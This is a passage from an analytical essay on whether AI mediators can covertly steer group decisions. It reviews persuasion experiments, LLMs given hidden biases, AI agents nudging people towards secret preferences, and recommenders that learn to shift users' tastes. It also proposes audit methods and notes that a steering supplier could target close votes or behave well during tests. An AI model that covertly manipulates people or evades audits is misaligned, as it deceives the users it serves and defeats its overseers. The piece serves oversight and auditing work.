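The models in the British experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values moved them less than either approach. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

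How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Training a model with ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. A council that tested its mediator in August could therefore have a noticeably more persuasive one by March without changing supplier or product.

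The more persuasive models were also less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant in the most persuasive conditions would hear six or seven false claims instead of one, but also about 15 accurate ones instead of five. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly but its persuasiveness did not increase.

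These results complicate the view that influence should be judged by its quality. Someone who changes their mind after 22 relevant claims looks well informed, but nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. A mediator could also steer with accurate facts alone. For example, it could mention ten points in favour of roads and only two in favour of the library, and fact-checking would not detect the imbalance.

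### A slant that nobody mentions

A covertly biased mediator has to look impartial, so it can't use every argument available to a chatbot that openly argues for a side, but people who suspect nothing may resist it less. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied covert bias with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person used a version of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew only that they were working with an AI.

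One task was much like the town committee's. Participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, showed their plan to the model, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final plan. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model was biased against their party.

| | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
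| Democrats, conservative model | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| Republicans, liberal model | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

With a budget of £100,000, each of these groups would have moved about £8,500 after an average of five messages to the model. The table compares people's final plans with their own first plans, but the differences from people who used the neutral model were also significant in 12 of 16 comparisons.

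The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but raised different considerations. The conservative model's arguments were about citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal model's were about equity and vulnerable residents. People in a meeting would find this bias hard to spot, because every consideration was relevant and might have come from a neutral mediator.

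Afterwards, 54% of the people with a biased model said that it was probably or definitely biased. To tell whether they did better than guessing, one would also need to know what share of the people with the neutral model said the same. If 40% did, for example, many of the correct answers would reflect a general suspicion of AI.

People who noticed the bias moved about as far as those who did not, though Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Noticing was also not random, because a model that pushed harder would have been both easier to spot and more influential. This could hide any protection that noticing gave. Among Democrats, those who said they knew more than most people about AI resisted the bias somewhat better on one of the opinion questions, but this was also only a correlation.

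### Writing assistants and warnings

An AI writing assistant can steer people's opinions as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, those people were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to report that opinion in a survey afterwards.

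*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that suggestions favouring the tests moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Attitudes moved even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions, so a group member who rejects a mediator's draft may still be influenced by having read it.

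Most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Their confidence is a weak safeguard against steering. Participants' satisfaction is an equally weak one, since people in the charity experiment preferred the mediators under which one cause lost money.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the assistant's bias would reduce its influence. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. The American voters in the election study knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted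 their opinions.

Spada and Vreeland's advice to warn participants about moderators may therefore do little for people who keep using a biased AI. But a committee that is warned of a bias can also switch the mediator off or replace it. People in these studies didn't have that choice, because they had to finish the task with the assistant provided.

### From one person to a group

No published experiment appears to have compared live groups whose mediator was secretly given a preferred outcome with groups whose mediator was neutral. Whether the results for individuals apply to groups is therefore untested. Groups might resist steering better than individuals, because one member who notices a slant can tell the rest. They might also resist it less well, because members whom the mediator has persuaded can persuade colleagues who have no reason to suspect them.

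The closest experiment is in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held video discussions with a spoken AI built on GPT-4o, which joined as a third participant rather than a facilitator. In each discussion, the AI was given a hidden preference and instructed to nudge the pair towards it. When the pair planned a school on Mars, for example, its assigned preference was to put cultural and creative spaces first. Every pair had an AI with a hidden preference, so there was no comparison group to show how far it moved their decisions.

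People were more likely to notice the steering when the AI spoke in front of both of them. They discussed its biases and pushed back together, though they admitted being more polite to it than they would have been alone. When each person consulted it in a private room, they did not notice its influence, because it came as encouragement. One participant asked about cooking as a way to bring students together. The AI praised the idea and suggested that students trace each ingredient around the world, which suited its preference for teaching that humanity is interconnected. People then took such suggestions back to their partners, often mentioning only the parts that supported their own case.

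This is a reason to be cautious about mediators that message members privately, as one version of the AI facilitator did in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment. Private messages can help a quiet member, but nobody else can see whether the mediator has told the roads supporters and the library supporters different things.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied how stubborn the AI members of a group were, without giving them a preferred result. People and AI agents met in random pairs over 40 rounds and tried to settle on a shared description of an abstract shape. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording weakened the group's agreement by about 10% and more than doubled the ratio of their influence on the ideas in the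 final description to their influence on its words. People at first resisted phrases they thought came from an AI, but increasingly gave in as the group converged. Describing a shape has far lower stakes than dividing a budget, and a committee of five with one mediator has a smaller proportion of AI than the groups that were one-third agents. When only one member in eight was an agent, the agents tended to adapt to the people.

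Experiments in real communities raise an ethical problem, because participants cannot consent to a hidden influence without learning of it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments by AI agents that researchers had secretly placed in an online debating forum. Moderators and users objected to the hidden automation and the invented identities, and the experiment was discontinued. A laboratory study could avoid most of these problems by getting consent to possible deception, keeping the stakes low and explaining everything afterwards. Fisher and colleagues did not tell participants beforehand that a model might be biased, but they chose fairly neutral topics, explained the deception afterwards and let people withdraw.

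### Why one committee cannot tell

Even an attentive committee has too little information to detect moderate steering, because committees differ so much from one another. Suppose roads receive 40% of the budget on average without steering and 45% with it, and that in both cases individual committees' results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If one committee gives roads 60%, that result is only about 1.24 times as likely with steering as without it. A councillor who had put the probability of steering at 50% should now raise it to about 55%.

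The remedy is to compare many committees. With equal numbers in two arms, one with the mediator and one without, the number of committees needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between committees and δ is the shift to be detected. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists (80% power). For a 5-point shift,

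n = 2 × 20² × 2.8² / 5² ≈ 251

| Shift in a project's average share | Committees needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 16 |
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 251 |
| 2 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 6,270 |

Detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many committees. A council with 20 committees in each arm would have about a 12% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, so a finding of no significant difference would be very weak evidence that there was no shift.

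The council can run the trial with fewer committees if it asks members for their preferred budgets before the meeting. If these have a correlation of 0.7 with the final budgets, adjusting for them removes about half of the variance, and the council needs about 128 committees in each arm instead of 251.

A supplier that steers on purpose can make detection harder by steering only some committees. If the mediator shifts the result by 5 points in only one committee in ten, the average shift is half a point, and an audit would need about 25,000 committees in each arm to detect it. The supplier could choose the committees where the vote is closest and lose little by leaving the others alone. An auditor should therefore compare close votes separately, and decide to do so before seeing the results.

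### Audits across many committees

Random assignment is the most direct audit. The council draws lots to decide which committees use the mediator, then compares their decisions with those of the other committees. Committees that volunteer for an AI mediator may already differ from the rest, for example by having younger members, and drawing lots avoids this bias. The method measures the mediator's effect on decisions, whatever the cause. Few councils have as many as 502 committees, but several could pool their results, or the supplier could run the comparison under an outside auditor's supervision.

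An audit should include some committees without AI, because a model can move people even when it has no instruction to take sides. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral model unexpectedly moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on the two topics that liberals usually support, and the liberal model had no detectable extra effect. An auditor who compared only those two models would have found no steering on these topics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also reports that spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions without any instruction to persuade.

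Another method is to swap the labels "roads" and "library" throughout a transcript about two invented projects, much as a council could swap supporters' names. Suppose the library has the weaker arguments in the original, and the summary gives it 40% of the space and roads 60%. After the swap, "roads" has the weaker arguments, so it would get 40% if the labels made no difference. Suppose it gets 52% instead. The roads label then averages 56% over both versions, which is 6 points more than an even split.

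This test needs no participants, so an auditor can repeat it thousands of times at little cost. *IssueBench* (2025) assembled millions of realistic requests for help with writing about political issues and found consistent biases in leading models. But such tests measure what a model writes, not what readers then decide. Swapping labels also works only where the arguments make sense under both labels, and it would miss the habit of restating exact sums, which doesn't depend on the label.

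Independent summaries can help a single committee as well as an auditor. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of leaving out the fifth member's remark. If their errors are unrelated, all three will omit it only 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same errors, all three will omit it 30% of the time. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies usually shifted a topic in the same direction. A summary written by a person would be more independent than one from a fourth model.

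A mediator can also keep a record of its reasons. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI facilitator that follows a plain-language rulebook and cites the rules behind each decision to step in or stay silent. An auditor could read the rulebook and find any rule that favours roads, but could detect the effect of an innocent-looking rule only from the results. In two live studies with 894 people, the facilitator had instructions to stay neutral, and participants moved towards the motions they discussed by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers call this shift slight, but it equals nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The discussion, rather than the facilitator, may have caused it.

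A supplier that wanted to hide steering would want its mediator to behave well during tests. Auditors can make the steering harder to hide by replaying real transcripts without notice and checking that they are testing the version committees use.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting the behaviour of a person or a group. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

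Summaries slanted because a contractor secretly paid for it seem deceptive enough, but the other conditions are harder to meet. An extra £5,000 for roads may not count as significant harm, and the record of one committee cannot show that it would have decided differently with unslanted summaries. The supplier's instructions to the model, or its correspondence with the contractor, would be better evidence than anything the members could provide.

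The Act also requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This requirement would not have helped participants in the budget experiment, who knew they were using an AI but not which way it leaned. Stricter rules cover systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. A system that helps a committee divide a budget is probably outside that category, and a supplier that advertises its mediator as neutral would deny any such intention.

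The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and other intermediaries. It places the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, pay for yearly independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. These duties could cover an AI feature on a large social network, though Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that existing law is enough even in that case. They would not cover a mediator that a small company sells to town councils. A council that wants its supplier to compare decisions across committees would probably have to require this in the contract.

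## Steering that nobody intended in recommender systems

A contractor can pay to have a mediator favour roads, but software can also come to push people in one direction when its designers wanted only more clicks. Researchers worked out how this might happen in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles each user sees. An AI mediator similarly chooses which remark to repeat or which question to ask next.

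### How counting clicks can reward a change of taste

Suppose a news app shows each reader two articles in a row, using one of two policies, or rules for choosing what to show. The first policy shows gardening articles, which the reader already likes and has a 0.6 chance of clicking each time. The second shows stories about a local scandal. The reader has a 0.5 chance of clicking the first story, but seeing it makes the reader more interested in scandal, so the chance of clicking the second is 0.8.

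| Policy | First article | Second article | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the reader's taste | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Change the reader's taste | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

If the designers train the app to get the next click, it will start with gardening, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If they train it to maximize total clicks, it will learn to start with scandal. They would probably use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions on many readers and gradually repeats those that led to higher totals. The app can learn this without any concept of a taste, as long as early scandal stories tend to precede more clicks in its data.

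Designers often give later clicks less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The scandal policy then wins if

0.5 + 0.8γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ

which is true whenever γ is above 0.5. An engineer might raise γ from 0.4 to 0.9 to keep readers coming back, without realising that the app would then start to change what they like.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call a change that a recommender causes in its users' tastes an induced preference shift. The shift amounts to steering if the same new taste, such as a taste for scandal, benefits the app with most readers, because the app then pushes thousands of people towards it.

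### What simulated users show

Three studies, all using simulated users, developed this idea formally. They show what a training method can learn, but not whether any real feed has learned it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether short-sighted training prevents the problem. They say that a system has an incentive to do whatever would raise its score, and that the incentive is hidden if training doesn't lead the system to act on it. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained it on the current round alone, so it should have learned to defect, and with simple training it almost always did.

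They then added an outer loop, which trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each copy's training still ignored future rounds. A copy that cooperated had probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it scored better in the comparison and was kept. Q-learning, another common training method, failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

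In a simulated news service, an outer loop that selected between copies of the recommender made it better at predicting clicks, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was expected even without this selection, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that seeing an article always increased interest in its topic. The mix of readers also changed faster, because a service can improve its predictions by losing the people whose clicks it predicts badly. A company that tests several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best figures is running much the same outer loop by hand.

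Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering by comparing a recommender system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. If the two ever make different recommendations, the real system is exploiting its influence over its users.

Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side, an assumption based on research on social media. The system learned to work in three phases:

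1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles to a user who now clicked them more often.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If those articles raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.75, the highest the simulation allowed, the last 15 recommendations gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks.

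The system did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist articles to the centrist, whose tastes it could not usefully change. It therefore steered people towards the extremes without favouring left or right, so comparing average opinion before and after would not have revealed the effect.

A much cruder policy earned similar numbers of clicks by recommending at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, yet the system learned it each time the researchers retrained it. The simulation cannot show how often this would happen in practice, because it used only five users in training and had a polarising effect built in.

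Carroll and colleagues compared a system trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-term engagement. They scored the articles users chose against the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had shown them articles at random. The last is a baseline meant to approximate having no recommender.

| Tastes used for scoring | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-term engagement |
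|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term system did better on the usual measure, but judged by its users' original tastes, what they chose gave them no benefit. The system steered their tastes towards a single region of the possible range, where they were easier to please. The short-sighted system did the same less strongly, so training on the next click reduces the steering but doesn't remove it.

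Carroll and colleagues also showed that a company might predict such shifts before releasing a new recommender. They trained a model on past clicks to estimate how tastes would change under each new policy, and its estimates ranked the policies in the same order as the true scores. However, the method needs a good account of how tastes lead to choices, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender could do better by changing people's tastes.

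### Experiments on real feeds

The mechanism can work on real people only if a feed can change them and the change leads them to click more later. Field experiments have mostly tested the first condition.

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. A 2023 summary with the same title from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Several political attitudes did not measurably change over three months, according to Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms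 shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that a more targeted change did affect how people felt about the other party. A browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week before the 2024 election, using a language model to pick out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. Moving these posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees cooler.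 Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees respectively.

A feed can steer people without their knowing. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "basically" could not notice the reordering.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the ranked feed to the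 chronological one had no comparable effect, even though about three times as many participants had started on the ranked feed.

The ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those people later went back to the chronological feed. This could explain why switching the ranking off changed so little, both on X and in the Facebook and Instagram experiment. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed might also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

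Nobody outside the company can tell from this experiment whether X meant to promote conservative posts. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect if the software simply favoured popular posts. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research that found a similar tilt on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it, but they caution that such effects depend on what a platform's owner wants.

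The largest of these trials of alternative rankings, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), aimed to reduce hostility between parties. It randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts, credible news and posts likely to interest both parties. Together they reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used a phone were less exposed to the alternative rankings.

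### Why the findings differ

One week of reordering had an effect and three months of chronological feeds did not, so length of exposure does not explain the pattern. The content that each experiment changed explains it better. Piccardi and colleagues cut users' exposure to one kind of hostile post by nine-tenths. A chronological feed changes the whole feed at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out, as when Facebook users saw less incivility but more untrustworthy content.

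Whether a study detects steering also depends on which outcomes it measures. X's ranked feed changed opinions about policies and current events, but had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on warmth towards the other party. A study that measured only those last two would have found no effect. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a similar split in an eight-week trial on Bluesky. After the election, a feed ranked by engagement made people think that partisans disliked each other more, but it did not detectably make their own opinions on issues more extreme.

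Switching a ranking on can have a different effect from switching it off, which matters for how the town council tests its mediator. If it withdraws the mediator from half of the committees that already use it, members may keep the opinions and habits they have acquired, and the council could wrongly conclude that the mediator never influenced them. It would get a better test by introducing the mediator to some committees that have never used it.

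All these trials could also miss effects that reach everybody. Clementson argues that people learn from ranking what kinds of post spread, and change what they write. Users with a chronological feed still read posts by people who have learned what ranks well. Similarly, if residents notice that the mediator repeats exact sums, supporters of every project may start to state exact sums, even in committees that do not use the mediator.

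There is less evidence that changing people's opinions gets a platform more clicks. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. Showing people fewer hostile political posts did not significantly change how much they used X. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. Training a system on time spent would therefore not create the same incentive to promote hostility on all three platforms.

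Optimizing a feed for engagement can also favor posts that people dislike, without changing their tastes. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports research suggesting that X promotes such posts because users reply to argue with them. A system that counts every reply as a success scores these arguments the same as replies from people who liked the post.

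### When a facilitator could learn to steer

Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the risk to a combination of two things: software that can learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones, and a definition of success based on engagement. Krueger and colleagues add that the same problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, because changing people's preferences can make them easier to satisfy. For an AI mediator, four conditions would have to hold:

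1. The supplier trains the mediator, or chooses between versions of it, using ratings, agreement or repeat use recorded after the mediator has intervened.
2. The interventions can change what members think or decide.
3. Some conclusions lead to better ratings than others.
4. The training or selection gives earlier interventions credit for later ratings.

The mediator would then learn to influence decisions, and it would steer them if the same kind of conclusion got better ratings in most committees.

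Suppose committees that agree on a three-way split rate their meeting 4.6 out of 5 on average, while those that choose mostly roads or mostly library rate it 4.1 because the losing side is unhappy. With the current mediator, 30% of committees choose the split, so the average rating is 0.3 × 4.6 + 0.7 × 4.1 = 4.25. A new version happens to mention compromises earlier, 50% choose the split, and the average rises to 4.35. The supplier sees the higher rating and releases the new version everywhere without looking at what the committees decided.

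As the charity experiment showed, the supplier would not learn of a problem from ratings. Repeat use has a further flaw, because if committees that wanted a clear winner stop using the mediator, the remaining ones will be those that like compromises, and the figures will improve again.

The mediators in the charity experiment did not learn from the groups they served, so training on the study's own ratings cannot explain the shift in donations. The developer of the underlying model may, however, have trained it on ratings of earlier conversations. The Habermas Machine comes closer to meeting the conditions, because its developers trained it on people's rankings of statements they had just read. A statement that changed a reader's mind could rank higher than one that only described the reader's opinion. But the training dealt with one statement at a time, so the system had less opportunity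 to learn a strategy spread over several steps.

Designers can try to write objectives that remove the incentive to steer. A council can also ask its supplier which figures it uses to train the mediator and to choose between versions, and whether it collects them before or after the mediator intervenes.

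## Can a facilitator be built without a goal of its own?

A supplier that stopped training its mediator on ratings and repeat use would still have to tell it when to speak and what to say. Any such instruction seems to give the mediator a goal:

1. A facilitator has to choose when and how to intervene.
2. It cannot choose without a standard that separates better interventions from worse ones.
3. To act on a standard is to pursue a goal.
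4. Therefore every facilitator has a goal.

The AI facilitator in the hiring experiment started with no information about the candidates' merits, but Córdova and colleagues still had to set a standard for a helpful message. Their instructions favoured a summary when members were discussing several qualities at once, a nudge when someone had contributed nothing of substance for several messages, and a counterargument when members agreed quickly without objection. They also ran pilot conversations to check that the facilitator did not interrupt productive exchanges or overlook silent members, so they had to judge which exchanges were productive.

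The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. A facilitator can have a goal about the process without having a stake in what the group decides. It has no such stake if it could meet its goal equally well whichever option won.

### Goals about the process

Equal speaking time passes this test if it is a simple rule. Five members can each take six minutes and still choose the roads, the library or the three-way split. The rule may help the youth club, but the mediator gains nothing when the club does well. Equal speaking time no longer passes if the supplier trains the mediator to make word counts as equal as possible by any means that work. The fifth member types most when the conversation is about the club, so the mediator could raise its score by keeping the club on the agenda.

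Whether a mediator that plays devil's advocate steers the committee depends partly on when it stops objecting. If it must raise one objection before any vote, it can do so whatever the committee decides. If the supplier instead scores it on how often committees abandon their first choice, it does better whenever the leading plan loses, so it would argue against any plan that was ahead. In a county where roads usually lead, it would regularly work against roads, even without any specific bias against them.

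The same distinction applies to time limits. A mediator that closes every meeting at nine o'clock can meet its standard whatever the committee concludes, although closing early helps whichever plan is ahead. A mediator that scores higher for shorter meetings can raise its score by favoring conclusions that are quick to reach. Suppose meetings last 20 minutes when the committee chooses mostly roads or mostly library, and 35 minutes when it works out a three-way split. If 30% of committees choose the split, the average meeting lasts 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5 minutes. If the mediator discourages the split until only 10% choose it, the average falls to 21.5 minutes.

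A fixed requirement that any conclusion can satisfy is therefore safer than a quantity to maximise. Once the mediator has met the requirement, it has no reason to look for more ways to improve its score. A goal such as "help the group finish efficiently" mentions no plan, but it may still give the mediator a quantity to maximise.

### Silence and fixed scripts

A facilitator that never acts needs no standard, but it doesn't facilitate either. Even its silence can affect people who expect it to speak. *Waiting for Pepper* (Savini, 2026) describes six one-hour discussions in which 24 people talked in small groups with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper paused for five to nearly 15 seconds before speaking. Savini, who facilitated, was at first unsure whether to fill the pauses, but came to think they slowed the groups down and gave people time to reflect.

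These are one facilitator's impressions, without a comparison group, and Pepper took part as an equal rather than as the chair. But a mediator's silence could plausibly have similar effects. If the town committee's mediator usually prompts quiet members but doesn't prompt the fifth member, the others may assume they can move on.

A program that follows a fixed script, such as posting "Has everyone spoken?" after ten minutes, makes no choices and applies no standard of its own. The script's author chose the question and the timing, so any goal is the author's, and the council can read the whole script in advance. The script can still change what people think, sometimes in ways its author did not want.

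*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with a chatbot that adapted to each person. The 1,173 American participants were split into 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants wrote answers to fixed questions about their opinion, what they actually knew, and how an opponent might argue. Others explored the same questions with the chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked by text for ten minutes with no AI present.

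The fixed questions were neutral, and to answer one of them people had to imagine the other side's reasoning. Yet people who answered the questions had slightly more extreme opinions afterward than people who watched the video (d = 0.14, p = 0.041). The result is exploratory and only just significant, but it fits a theory, cited by Li and colleagues, that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe.

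### A chatbot that asks questions

The chatbot's instructions come close to specifying a facilitator with no goal about the conclusion. The chatbot was instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise anyone's position, try to make people less extreme, or invent counterarguments just to challenge them. It did have goals about the process. People were supposed to leave able to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand the opposing side. The chatbot could also raise a competing consideration itself, which meant choosing which one to raise.

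Groups that prepared with the chatbot had better discussions than groups that watched the video (d = 0.31) or answered the fixed questions (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The scores come from the Discourse Quality Index, whose criteria include justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38), but not in groups without opposing views.

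One weakness is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the conversations and scored the discussions, so it may have led people to write in a style it rates highly. This is less of a concern because its scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages.

Li and colleagues also measured opinions on a seven-point scale at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion.

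| | Chatbot | Fixed questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating during the preparation | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change from start to finish, in either direction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's furthest-apart members during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but they did not change them more overall. Average opinion moved about a third of a point against both facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and the direction of change did not differ between the three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot does not systematically steer people.

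This is encouraging, because few studies of AI in deliberation have measured both the quality of discussion and the direction of opinion. But each policy had only about 43 groups in each condition, so a small shift on one policy could easily have gone undetected. Opinions also drew closest together in the chatbot groups, though Li and colleagues report no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. They warn that even a carefully neutral AI could subtly steer people. Their chatbot was also used only before the groups met, so the experiment did not test how it would behave while chairing a discussion.

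### Keeping the facilitator blind

A facilitator that does not know which option is best cannot deliberately steer a group toward that option, but can still make the group more likely to choose it, as the hiring experiment showed.

The facilitator in that experiment also did not stay blind, because it read every message and learned about the candidates as members revealed what they knew. When it played devil's advocate, it had to choose which of two other candidates to present as an alternative to the leading one. It may also have encouraged agreement itself, since Córdova and colleagues found that groups with the facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice.

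Blinding is harder outside a laboratory because a language model's training data contain a great deal about roads, libraries and youth clubs, whereas invented job candidates have no reputation. The council could rename the plans A, B and C, but any mention of potholes would reveal which plan was for roads. Córdova and colleagues also leave open whether their facilitator would help when a decision has no correct answer, as with most budgets.

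### Rewarding unchanged opinions

Stray explains how a supplier worried about influence could reward a mediator for leaving opinions unchanged: hold many conversations, measure how far people's voting intentions shift, and adjust the model until the shift is close to zero. But the model would learn to stop people changing their minds, if necessary by arguing with them, hiding important information or lying. Kroner Dale and colleagues make the same objection and point out that users may want to change their minds.

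Suppose a member rates the roads plan at 70 out of 100, but would lower this to 50 after seeing the youth club's accounts. If the penalty is the square of the change, the mediator loses (50 − 70)² = 400 points if the member sees the accounts and nothing if it withholds them. Penalizing change therefore gives the mediator a goal, which is to keep members' opinions as they were when they arrived.

A more careful version would compare the member's final opinion with the opinion they would have had without the mediator. If the member would have seen the accounts anyway, the mediator now loses 400 points by hiding them and nothing by mentioning them. But if nobody would have noticed the accounts without the mediator, then to avoid a penalty it must either keep quiet about them or talk the member back up to 70. This makes neutrality of effect an objective that many members would not want a mediator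 to pursue.

The supplier could also measure success only by the mediator's average effect across many committees, and a mediator could bring that average down to zero by pushing some committees towards roads and others towards the library.

### Approval and consensus

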